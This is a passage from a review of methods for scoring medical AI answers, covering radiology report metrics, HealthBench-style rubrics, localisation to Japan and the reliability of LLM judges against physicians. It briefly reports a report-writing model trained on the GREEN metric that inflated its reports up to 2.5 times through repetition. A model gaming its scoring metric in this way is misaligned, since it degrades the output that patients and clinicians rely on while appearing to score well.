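*Ran Score* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extended the list to 21 labels and gave rare findings the same weight as common ones. Its labelling system reached an average F1 of 0.956 against six radiologists' labels, but the team tested it on the same 300 reports they had used to refine the system's instructions. They also left out findings that the radiologists had marked as uncertain, even though uncertainty often determines what should happen next.

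RadGraph keeps more of each report's detail. According to the review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, it turns each report into a network of clinical terms (nodes) and the relations between them (links). A link might connect "opacity" to "left lung". RadGraph F1 is the average of the F1 scores for matching nodes and matching links.

ReXVal, the main test set for these metrics, has 50 original chest X-ray reports, each paired with four other reports. Six radiologists compared the 200 pairs and counted the errors, separating clinically significant ones from the rest. *Faithful AI in Medicine* describes an early comparison with radiologists' scores in which BERTScore and RadGraph F1 were more reliable than BLEU and label matching.

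### Counting errors with a language model

In *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a language model lists the findings that two reports share and sorts the errors into six types. These cover false findings, missing findings, wrong location, wrong severity, and comparisons with earlier scans that the report invents or leaves out. The score is:

GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

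A report with four matched findings and one significant error scores 0.80. Ostmeier and colleagues trained a small model for this task on 100,000 pairs of reports in which GPT-4 had marked the errors.

On ReXVal, GREEN correlated with the radiologists' total error counts with a tau of 0.63, only slightly higher than RadGraph F1 (0.57) and ROUGE-L (0.56) but well above BLEU (0.35). The number of errors GREEN found correlated much better, with a tau of 0.79. It is unclear how close this is to human performance, because Ostmeier and colleagues give two very different figures for agreement among the radiologists, 0.81 and a range of 0.48 to 0.64.

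GREEN counts all significant errors equally. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, weight each abnormal finding by its importance: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it needs action but is not urgent, 0.25 if it needs no action, and 0 if it is expected or harmless. The weight can depend on the patient. Calcium in the aorta counts for nothing in a 75-year-old but may count for 0.5 in a 25-year-old. Leaving aside details such as size and location, the score is:

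CRIMSON = (weight of matched findings − weight of false findings) ÷ weight of all findings in the reference

Suppose the reference describes a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung that can quickly kill) and an extra rib in the neck, which needs no action but is worth recording. Their weights are 1 and 0.25. A report that mentions only the pneumothorax scores 0.80 and one that mentions only the rib scores 0.20, whereas an ordinary F1 would give both 0.67. A matched finding with a serious mistake, such as the wrong side of the body, earns partial credit.

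On ReXVal, Baharoon and colleagues report a tau of 0.61 to 0.71 between CRIMSON and the number of significant errors, depending on which group of 50 pairs they used. With a weighted count of errors, tau was higher, at 0.77 to 0.80. They also built 30 difficult cases in which three radiologists had agreed on the ranking of the reports. CRIMSON matched the radiologists' ranking in all 30 cases, GREEN in 10 and ROUGE-L in 2. The cases test the principles the team used to design CRIMSON, so a perfect score was likely.

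An outside test of CRIMSON gave a less favourable but still positive result. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used ReEvalMed, a set of 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. Half of the pairs contain an error that could change the patient's care, and the other half contain only harmless differences. CRIMSON sorted 78% of the pairs correctly.

GREEN and CheXbert were right about 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and BLEU was right only 19% of the time. A serious error may change a single word while a harmless rewording changes many. ROUGE ranked the anaemia answers in the wrong order for the same reason. ReEvalMed focuses on such difficult pairs, so the results do not show how often BLEU fails on ordinary reports.

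General-purpose models asked to find the errors can also flag harmless differences. GPT-5.1 recognised 98.5% of the significant errors but passed only 42.5% of the harmless pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better balanced, at 91.5% and 84%. When Lu and colleagues split Claude's task into finding the differences and then judging them, its accuracy on harmless pairs fell to 51%. Such scores therefore depend on the instructions as well as the model.

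### Answering questions from the report

*ReportQA* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reader could get the same information from the generated report as from the original. A language model first sorts the original report's content into categories chosen by radiologists. Templates then turn the sorted content into multiple-choice questions, such as whether a finding is present, where it is and how large it is.

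The team removes questions that a model can answer without seeing any report, and questions that it often gets wrong even with the original report. Nearly 100 questions per report remain, and the model answers them using only the generated report. The score, QAScore, combines accuracy on findings that are present with a penalty for invented findings. If the generated report omits a finding, every question about that finding counts as wrong.

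The test set was RadEvalX, in which two radiologists marked the errors in 100 generated chest X-ray reports. QAScore had the highest tau, at 0.39, followed by GREEN at 0.31 and CheXbert at 0.29.

GREEN's tau on RadEvalX was only half its value on ReXVal, and RadGraph F1's fell from 0.57 to 0.12. One possible reason is that a single model generated all the reports in RadEvalX, so they may have differed less in quality. RadEvalX's error counts are also less reliable because they came from two radiologists, while ReXVal's came from six. Correlation with radiologists' judgments on one test set is therefore weak evidence that the metric will work on another.

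### Matching reports finding by finding

In *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists every finding in each report, including normal ones, and then pairs those that concern the same thing. Fixed rules and the model grade the differences, and the score is the number of errors. Normal findings matter because they may answer the question that prompted the scan. If a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung, leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error. CRIMSON would miss this error because it considers only abnormal findings.

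Corbière and colleagues tested RadMatch on four sets of reports annotated by radiologists. One was their own set of 300 altered CT reports, each read by two radiologists.

| Test set | Errors counted | RadMatch | Best earlier metric | Between radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal (chest X-ray) | All | 0.79 | – | 0.81 |
| RadPref (chest X-ray) | Significant | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |
| Body CT | Significant | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
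| Body CT | All | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

On a fourth set, of 624 chest X-ray reports, RadMatch reached 0.52, more than twice the best earlier result. The gain on ReXVal is less clear, because RadMatch's tau of 0.79 is well above the 0.63 for GREEN's score but equal to the tau for a plain count of the errors GREEN finds.

The separate steps also added little accuracy. Simply asking the same language model how many errors a report contained worked about as well on most tests, and better on all CT errors (0.66 against 0.53).

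RadMatch's advantage is that a person can check its decisions. Radiologists who reviewed them on 60 studies confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted. They agreed less with its ratings of significance, keeping only 75 of its 100 "significant" labels. But the radiologists also disagreed with each other about significance, with a tau of 0.40 for significant CT errors.

### Why success with radiology reports carries over only partly to advice

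Two radiology reports on the same scan describe the same image, which shows whether a lung has collapsed even if one radiologist forgets to mention it. Corbière and colleagues can therefore treat an abnormality missing from the original report as absent. They accept that this is sometimes wrong, because the radiologist may have left out a real one.

Advice can't be checked against an image the way a radiology report can. If a reference answer doesn't mention a stool test, recommending one isn't necessarily wrong. The writer may have preferred another approach, followed an older guideline, or thought the test too obvious to include.

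Applying CRIMSON's formula to the anaemia example shows the effect, though its designers did not intend it for advice. If the referral has a weight of 1 and every other action 0.5, the reference answer's referral and iron tablets total 1.5. Answer B contains both and scores 1.00, which corrects ROUGE's worst error. Answer C contains only the tablets and scores 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

An answer that recommends a stool test, a coeliac test, the referral and iron would follow the 2025 British advice. But the two tests are missing from the reference, so they would count as false findings, and the score would be (1.5 − 1.0)/1.5 = 0.33, the same as for the incomplete answer. Answer A, which is dangerous, would also get 0.33, because CRIMSON ignores negative statements and would treat "no need to refer" as a missing referral.

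A RadMatch-style error count would rank the up-to-date answer last, because it has two unsupported actions while answers A and C have one error each. Extracting the actions more carefully could not fix this, because the problem is the reliance on a single reference. A metric for advice would need to account for which actions are acceptable, essential or dangerous for the particular patient.

A list of matched actions, like the fixed fields of an action card, can fail to show that an answer wrongly makes the specialist visit depend on a positive stool test. The radiologists agreed least about how much such a difference matters.

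### Where cheap metrics are still useful

ROUGE's main advantage is speed. Ostmeier and colleagues measured about 0.015 seconds per report for ROUGE and 1.06 seconds for GREEN with batch processing. At those rates, scoring 100,000 answers would take 25 minutes with ROUGE and more than a day with GREEN. ROUGE also runs on an ordinary computer, so patients' reports don't have to leave the hospital.

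Overlap metrics suit tasks in which the wording should stay the same. They can help check whether a model has copied a test's name, value and unit correctly, although an exact match for each field is better than an average over the whole text. Developers can also use them to compare a model's answers before and after an update. Clinicians can then start with the answers that show a large drop in overlap, although such a drop doesn't mean that the new answer is worse.

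Corbière and colleagues note that some CT models write nearly identical reports for different patients. Evaluators can check for a similar fault in advice, without reference answers, by comparing a model's answers with each other. High overlap between the advice for two people with very different results would be a warning sign.

Even the better metrics become less trustworthy when developers train a model to score well on them. Corbière and colleagues cite a project that used GREEN as the training target for a report-writing model. The model's reports grew to up to 2.5 times their previous length, mostly through repetition.

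## Scoring against a list of criteria written for each case

Before grading starts, clinicians can write a rubric for each case, which lists what a good answer should contain and what it must not contain, and gives each item points. It identifies the actions that are essential, acceptable or dangerous for that patient. A person or a language model then marks each item as met or not met. The grader doesn't compare the answer with another text, so wording matters far less than it does for ROUGE.

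### The anaemia answers, scored by criteria

The score is usually the points earned, divided by the total of the positive points:

score = points for all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points

A negative criterion describes something the answer should not do, so meeting it costs points. For the 62-year-old man with iron deficiency anaemia, a physician might write four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
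|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names iron deficiency | +5 | met | met | met |
| Advises looking for bleeding | +10 | – | met | – |
| Advises taking iron | +3 | met | met | met |
| Discourages investigation | −10 | met | – | – |
| **Score** | | −2/18 ≈ −0.11 | 18/18 = 1.00 | 8/18 ≈ 0.44 |

This is the clinical order, with the correct answer first and the dangerous one last. An answer that named the deficiency and followed the 2025 British advice would also score 18/18. It would lose no points for including a stool test and a coeliac test because they meet no negative criterion, whereas CRIMSON's formula counted them as false findings.

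The weights are still a matter of judgment. Answer C scores 0.44 even though its omission could be fatal. If the physician added a 10-point penalty for recommending no investigation, answer C would fall to −2/18 and answer A to −12/18. OpenAI's HealthBench penalises some omissions heavily. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted part of it for Japan and found that models incurred the largest penalties, of 8 to 10 points, mostly on criteria about completeness.

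Other teams have changed the formula. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives an answer a total score of zero if it makes any safety-critical error. Under that rule, answer C would keep its 0.44 unless the physician had listed the missing referral as a safety-critical error. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a set of 2,500 Chinese cases, requires an answer to cover a minimum share of the list.

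### What HealthBench contains

HealthBench's 5,000 conversations come with 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten each. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the 262 physicians who helped OpenAI build the benchmark have practised in 60 countries. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others came from people deliberately testing models for weaknesses. Each conversation ends with a message from a patient or clinician, and the model under test writes the reply.

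Each criterion carries up to 10 points, positive or negative, and belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. A single conversation can have a negative score, but the average over all conversations has to lie between 0 and 1.

OpenAI sorted the conversations into seven themes. The table gives the size of each theme and the scores of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, as listed in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025).

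| Theme | Conversations | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency referrals | 482 | 0.661 |
| Communication suited to the user's expertise | 919 | 0.575 |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,070 | 0.493 |
| Response depth | 360 | 0.473 |
| Health data tasks | 477 | 0.398 |
| Global health | 1,098 | 0.398 |
| Seeking context | 594 | 0.377 |

Health data tasks, the theme closest to advice on a diagnostic report, make up 9.5% of HealthBench conversations. The theme also covers other work. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) found that its recurring criteria included correct layout of a clinical note as well as accurate interpretation of test reports. Questions about test results may also appear under other themes, so the share of HealthBench that starts from a diagnostic report is unknown. Zhou and colleagues, who built MedRealMM, class HealthBench as synthetic and text-only,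 so it does not test whether a model can read a photographed report.

### HealthBench scores

HealthBench scores depend heavily on which version a developer uses. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59.8% on the full set and 31.6% on HealthBench Hard, a selection of 1,000 difficult conversations. The same model scored 92.8% on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated.

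HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 real chats with clinicians, adjusts scores for length:

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

Every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000 therefore costs about 2.9 points out of 100, and an answer shorter than 2,000 characters gains a little. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies the same adjustment to HealthBench Hard. It gives these adjusted scores for models running without extended reasoning:

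| Model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.2 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0 | 57.8 |
| KMed-31B | 25.3 | 43.1 |

Among newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 62.7 on the 79 conversations in JHealthBench-L, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.3 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 57.4, all without a length adjustment. Hisada and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with scores on the English original, because they changed many of the criteria.

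OpenAI also has an interest in the results. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes using HealthBench to measure the product's progress. Results from other developers are therefore a useful check, although those developers have products to promote too.

### Checking HealthBench's grader against physicians

In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 judges whether a reply meets each criterion. To check its reliability, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgments of the same kind from physicians. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report that GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against these judgments. Macro F1 averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the more common verdict does not dominate. Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme.

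GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Yang and colleagues add that it matched or exceeded the average physician in five of the seven themes and never ranked in the bottom third.

However, the 60,896 judgments cover only 34 criteria, which recur across many conversations, so they don't directly test GPT-4.1 on the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual cases. A grader might reliably recognise that a reply asks for missing information, yet miss that "a camera test" meets a criterion about endoscopy.

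### Drafting criteria from a doctor's reply

For MedRealMM, Zhou and colleagues saved physicians' time by having Claude Opus 4.7 draft each list of criteria from the original doctor's reply. Each criterion is worth between −20 and +20 points. In each of three review rounds, physicians pointed out missing items, wrong weights and medical mistakes, and a model revised the list.

In a case of athlete's foot, the first draft of the criteria gave 8 points for recommending both a full course of treatment and daily foot care. A physician corrected the length of the course and asked for the two recommendations to be separate items. These became worth 5 and 3 points, so an answer could earn credit for one without the other.

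Each finished list has 3 to 19 criteria, up to seven of them negative. Some lists have no negative criteria, so dangerous advice on those cases can lose points only by failing to meet a positive criterion. The length limits reflect the online hospital's cap on how much a doctor can write in one reply.

MedRealMM uses nearly the same formula as HealthBench but raises any negative case score to zero. Answer A would therefore score 0, the same as a blank reply. HealthBench would include Answer A's −0.11 in the average, so a model would score lower for giving that advice than for saying nothing.

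Zhou and colleagues also had physicians apply the criteria to Claude Opus 4.7's answers in 200 cases. The physicians' marks gave the model 59.5 out of 100, while three LLM judges gave it between 49.3 and 52.7. Most of the difference came from positive criteria, which the physicians marked as met more often. An absolute score of about 50 on MedRealMM may therefore be lower than physicians would have given.

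Agreement between the physicians and each judge, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.81 to 0.83. AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "met" verdicts, which makes it more stable than Cohen's kappa when one verdict is much more common. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the two graders had a raw agreement of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.44, but their AC1 would be 0.88. An AC1 of 0.82 is therefore not evidence that a judge is better than one with a kappa of 0.70.

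### Yes/no questions instead of rating scales

Criteria that a grader marks as met or not met may also make human grading more consistent. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes a Google experiment with questions about diabetes, heart disease and obesity. The researchers broke broad rating scales into many specific yes/no questions. Raters' answers to these questions had a significantly higher intraclass correlation than their ratings on the scales.

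The full list of questions took people too long to complete, so the researchers kept only those relevant to each case, as voted by three medical experts. This cut grading time by more than half, making it shorter than with the rating scales, and agreement remained high. Google's Gemini model could also select the questions. It judged relevance correctly only 77% of the time, but agreement improved as much as it did with the experts' selection.

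Another experiment resembles giving advice on laboratory results. The researchers used health data from 141 people with metabolic conditions and had a model answer questions with and without their key biomarkers. An automatic grader using the yes/no questions consistently gave lower scores to the answers written without the biomarkers. With rating scales, the difference was smaller and less consistent. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers had also told the model not to use personal health data in the answers written without the biomarkers.

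A yes/no verdict also loses detail. For example, "You may want to find out why your iron is low" hints at an investigation without recommending one, but a grader has to give it either all 10 points or none. Metwally and McDuff acknowledge that the finer levels of a rating scale can sometimes be useful.

### Reusing criteria across cases

Many criteria express the same principle in different words. For example, one may forbid inventing a laboratory result and another inventing a symptom. Yang and colleagues at the health technology company Optum grouped the criteria from HealthBench's health data tasks by similarity of meaning. Experts then refined the groups, which left 29 general criteria. Two experts checked 500 of the group assignments and judged 95% of them correct, with a kappa of 0.9 between the two experts.

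For each new question, a language model selects the criteria that apply, usually 11 or 12 of the 29. Selection matters because some criteria would be wrong for most patients, such as one that requires a combination of treatments.

Yang and colleagues used the criteria mainly to improve models. Adding the selected criteria to GPT-5's instructions raised its HealthBench score for context awareness from 0.23 to 0.50, but raised its accuracy score only from 0.64 to 0.69. Context awareness includes noticing that information is missing. GPT-5 could apparently do this much more often than it did without the added criteria, so a low score on such criteria may reflect a model's default behavior more than its ability.

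The team scored every model with the original physician-written lists, so the study doesn't show that 29 general criteria can replace case-specific ones in grading. For the anaemic man, a general criterion would require "appropriate tests" without mentioning the gut. The grader would have to know that endoscopy is appropriate, knowledge that a case-specific list supplies.

### Errors that no criterion covers

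A grader using a list can only reward or penalise what the list's writer thought of. The answer "You have iron deficiency. Take iron and have a stool test, and see a specialist only if it is positive" would probably score 18/18 on the four anaemia criteria, because a stool test is a way of looking for bleeding. That advice is wrong under current British guidance. An answer that recommended ten times the safe dose of iron could also get full marks.

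*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested this by inserting errors into answers to 500 HealthBench questions. The existing criteria missed clinically meaningful errors, particularly ones that a physician could not have predicted. The errors were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often models make them on their own.

Adding criteria for specific types of error caught some of the errors, as did letting the grader look up medical sources. But both methods also flagged the original answers, which might mean false alarms or real mistakes that nobody had noticed. Another option is a catch-all criterion, such as the one among Yang and colleagues' 29 that penalises any "unsafe, conflicting or potentially harmful advice". This again leaves the grader to decide what is unsafe, much like an LLM judge working without clinician-written criteria.

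Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object to relying on experts' opinions at all, because a benchmark that treats human opinion as the truth cannot easily recognise advice better than any expert's. They want evaluations to use the outcomes of treatment instead. Challand and Li objected to judging advice by a single patient's outcome, but the evidence for giving the anaemic man an endoscopy comes from the results of many similar patients.

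Using published guidance as the standard partly solves this problem, because the guidance draws on such evidence. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) uses *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians, instead of having physicians write criteria. But *BMJ Best Practice* is still one publisher's interpretation of the evidence, and its recommendations may differ from national guidelines.

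### Whether long answers have an advantage

An answer that covers more points has more chances to meet a positive criterion. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), answers to the same medical question ranked an average of 1.3 places higher for each doubling of length, after controlling for which model wrote them. In a second dataset of longer conversations, the gain was as much as three places.

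Longer answers may score higher because they are more complete. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that longer answers to the same question tended to score higher with all six of its LLM judges. But two models had almost identical average scores (0.875 and 0.868), even though one wrote about 230 characters per answer and the other about 520. The paper concludes that the judges rewarded answers for the criteria they covered, not for their length. These answers were far shorter than most replies to HealthBench questions, so the finding may not apply to replies of several thousand characters.

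Even if the judges are fair, a patient may overlook an urgent referral among a dozen lesser suggestions. The length adjustment in HealthBench Professional only weakly discourages such long lists. A 100-character sentence lowers the score by 0.3 points out of 100, while advising iron tablets would add nearly 17 points in the anaemia example. A model would still score higher by adding every suggestion that had a reasonable chance of meeting a criterion.

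The adjustment can still change comparisons between models. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. GPT-5.6 Sol led by 16 points with the adjustment and would lead by about 9 without it, an estimate calculated from the adjusted scores.

Developers can also tailor answers to the scoring formula. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system for answering HealthBench Professional's questions that was told to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters. The average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which would add 4.7 points if the answers still met the same criteria. The system was also told to cut filler and keep doses and warning signs, so patients might benefit too. But answers below 2,000 characters averaged only 0.47, compared with 0.68 for those of 2,000 to 3,000.

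Answers can also get shorter after training on criteria. Yang and colleagues trained a model with their reusable criteria, and its average answer fell from 683 tokens (words or parts of words) to 364.

### Criteria from another country

Hisada and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to assess how much of HealthBench would suit Japan. The model rated 82% of the conversations as usable without changes, but only 39% of the criteria. The criteria counts add up to 5,000, the number of conversations in HealthBench, so the model apparently classified each conversation's list of criteria as a whole. A single local detail could therefore mark a whole list as needing changes.

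JHealthBench-L gives stronger evidence because physicians checked it. GPT-5.5 proposed changes to medicines, emergency numbers, guidelines, units and laboratory reference ranges. A specialist then revised each case, and two other physicians reviewed it. Hisada and colleagues graded the same answers with these criteria and with a plain translation of the originals. Where the team had changed a criterion's text, the verdict flipped 17.7% of the time. Regrading with unchanged criteria flipped 7.3% of verdicts, so the new text accounted for a substantial part of the flips.

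In one conversation about chest pain, originally from Brazil, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly told the Japanese user to call 119 for an ambulance. The answer scored 0.51 under the translated criteria, which required a Brazilian emergency number and penalised it for not suggesting aspirin. The same answer scored 0.84 under the Japanese criteria.

The average score of the 18 models rose by only 0.027 after localisation, and their ranking stayed similar (Kendall's tau 0.82). A translated benchmark may therefore be good enough to choose between models, but it does not reliably show whether a particular answer is safe for a local patient.

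Localising a benchmark also takes much less work than writing one. Hisada and colleagues allotted an hour of physicians' time per case, or about 80 hours in total. Specialists had to rewrite only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch.

### Criteria that physicians dispute

More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control were already in HealthBench. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first aid. Another case awarded 7 points for advice to stop a medication and deducted 10 for the same advice, apparently because several physicians had contributed criteria that nobody reconciled.

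Physicians can also agree on a criterion and disagree about whether an answer meets it. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases in OpenAI's grader check, nearly all of which had two physicians grading. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met overall. At that rate they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.36.

For the case-specific criteria in JHealthBench-L, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgments before any discussion. This agreement rate is close to HealthBench's, but kappa was higher, at 0.51. Agreement of 75.6% with a kappa of 0.51 implies chance agreement of about 50%, which suggests that "met" and "not met" were about equally common.

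Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain little of the disagreement in HealthBench. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular combination of conversation, answer and criterion, or on chance. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

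Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. A benchmark that gave the patient's age, sex and history with each diagnostic report might therefore reduce disagreement. The reduction could be small, because this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

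Keeping only the criteria that physicians agree on can make models harder to tell apart, as HealthBench Consensus illustrates. Six of the seven models in OpenAI's 2025 comparison scored between 88.7% and 92.8% on it. On the full HealthBench, the same six ranged from 32.0% to 59.8%.

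## Language models as graders, checked against clinicians

HealthBench uses an LLM judge, GPT-4.1, to grade answers against a list of criteria. Other judges work without a list and either rate answers on a scale or choose the better of two.

Researchers have quickly adopted LLM judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used them. Seven dated from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. OpenAI's models were judges in 90 of the 134.

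Median raw agreement between model judges and experts was 0.83 across 13 studies, and median Cohen's kappa was 0.78 across ten. These medians are high, but they combine tasks as different as checking the quality of medical images and grading counselling. Correlations between judges' and experts' scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, and the low ones came mostly from open-ended counselling and clinical text, which are closer to consultation answers.

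### Single scores and choices between two answers

In the simplest design, the judge scores one answer to one question at a time. For example, it could rate each of the three answers for the anaemic man from 1 to 5 for completeness. A developer can then report the share of answers that scored below a chosen level, but that share depends on how strictly the judge scores.

In a pairwise design, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. The judge's strictness then matters much less, but the result is only relative. A good judge would pick answer C, which never mentions endoscopy, over answer A, which tells the man he doesn't need one, but that choice would not reveal that C is also unsafe.

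When choosing between two answers, language models seem to agree with people less often on specialist advice than on ordinary chat. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites over 80% agreement between strong judges and people on general chat tasks. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose between pairs of answers in their own fields. The judge agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%, while random choices would agree about half the time. The models in that study are now old.

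Researchers can also use a panel, in which several models grade the same answer and a majority vote or an average decides.

### Position, length and self-preference

A judge may score whichever answer comes first higher. Researchers can correct for this by running each pair in both orders, or avoid it by having the judge score each answer separately. A bias toward longer answers is harder to correct for, because a longer answer may be more complete, as the mixed evidence on HealthBench-style scoring showed.

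Model judges also tend to favour their own writing. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, with 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Five models answered every question, and those five and four others judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers then compared each model's verdicts on its own answers with unrelated models' verdicts on the same answers.

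Four of the five models passed their own answers more often than unrelated judges did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, passed its own answers 4 points less often. In five of six comparisons, judges also passed answers from other models in their own family more often than unrelated judges did.

These differences could reflect general leniency rather than favouritism, since a judge that was lenient with every model would also pass more of its own answers than other judges would. To separate the two, the researchers would have to subtract each judge's leniency towards unrelated models. Whatever the cause, the effect is large enough to reorder models that are a few points apart.

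Hiding the author's name may not remove self-preference bias. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites work that links this bias to how familiar the text is to the judge, whichever model wrote it. Li and colleagues also warn that related models may have the same knowledge gaps, so a judge can pass an error it would have made itself.

### Detecting what an answer leaves out

Errors of omission are hard for a judge to detect because nothing in the text is wrong. Answer C leaves out the search for bleeding that iron deficiency in a man of 62 calls for, and a judge without this medical knowledge cannot recognise that the answer is dangerous.

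In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested language models as graders on two sets of patient-style questions. The first, MedExpert, has 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians recorded what each answer left out and how much harm the omissions could do. The second set was 1,281 conversations from HealthBench. Three models judged every answer, using a three-point scale, a five-point scale or a checklist. For the two scales, the researchers also tried prompts with worked examples.

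They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen incomplete answer lower than a randomly chosen complete one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Excluding one checklist test with a flawed design, the AUC was 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench.

Such a judge saves clinicians no work. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, they would have to read 90% to 92% of all the answers, about as many as if they chose answers at random.

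Adding worked examples raised the judges' recall without making them better at distinguishing incomplete answers from complete ones. With the five-point scale on HealthBench, GPT-5 Mini's recall of incomplete answers rose from 0.68 to 0.84, but its AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Recall rose because the model flagged more answers overall, including more of the complete ones, so reporting recall alone would have made the change look like an improvement.

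DeLucia and colleagues also compared the judges' reasons with the clinicians'. When both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in 24.6% of cases, partly matched in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. In one case, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician's reason was the lack of a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's reason was the lack of advice on when to stop and seek care, and on conditions that make weightlifting unsafe.

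This matters when a developer uses the judge's comments to improve answers. Suppose a judge marked answer C incomplete because it does not warn that iron tablets can cause constipation. The judge would get credit for matching the clinician's verdict, but a developer who followed its comment would add the constipation warning and still leave out the referral.

The study has several weaknesses. The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, a medical model called OpenBioLLM-70B, and GPT-5 Mini, none of which was among the strongest models of 2026. The HealthBench labels did not come directly from clinicians either. GPT-4.1 produced them by checking HealthBench's "ideal" answers against physicians' criteria, and an answer counted as complete if it met at least 75% of them. (An appendix gives a stricter definition, under which it had to meet all of them.)

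The GPT-4.1 labels alone cannot explain the judges' poor results, because the judges did even worse on MedExpert, where clinicians recorded the omissions themselves. The results are hard to interpret without knowing how often two clinicians would list the same omissions. If they often differed, even a perfect judge could not match the labels closely.

The 24.6% figure is less certain than the AUCs. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, decided whether the reasons matched. DeLucia and colleagues say they left the flawed checklist test out of this analysis, but their published counts add up to 27,135 verdicts, and at most 23,472 were possible without that test.

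### Ranking systems on doctors' real questions

Newer, stronger model judges also had trouble with a different task. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared answers from OpenEvidence (a clinical search tool), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 620 questions that US doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. In all, 149 physicians made 1,156 pairwise comparisons of answers in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written each answer. They judged the answers on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking, and completeness.

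The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five qualities. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs. They usually agreed with the physicians about the best system but ordered the others differently. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking and the physicians'. The last column converts tau into pairs of systems, assuming tau is averaged over the five qualities. Four systems make six pairs for each quality, or 30 in all.

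| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| Panel of all three | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

With so few pairs, tau is a coarse measure. Reversing a single pair would have moved the panel's result from −0.067 to 0. Some pairs also had no clear order. On accuracy, the physicians' margin of wins over losses was −1.5 percentage points for Claude and −2.1 for Gemini, which is practically a tie. Putting Gemini ahead would still lower a judge's tau as much as a serious mistake would.

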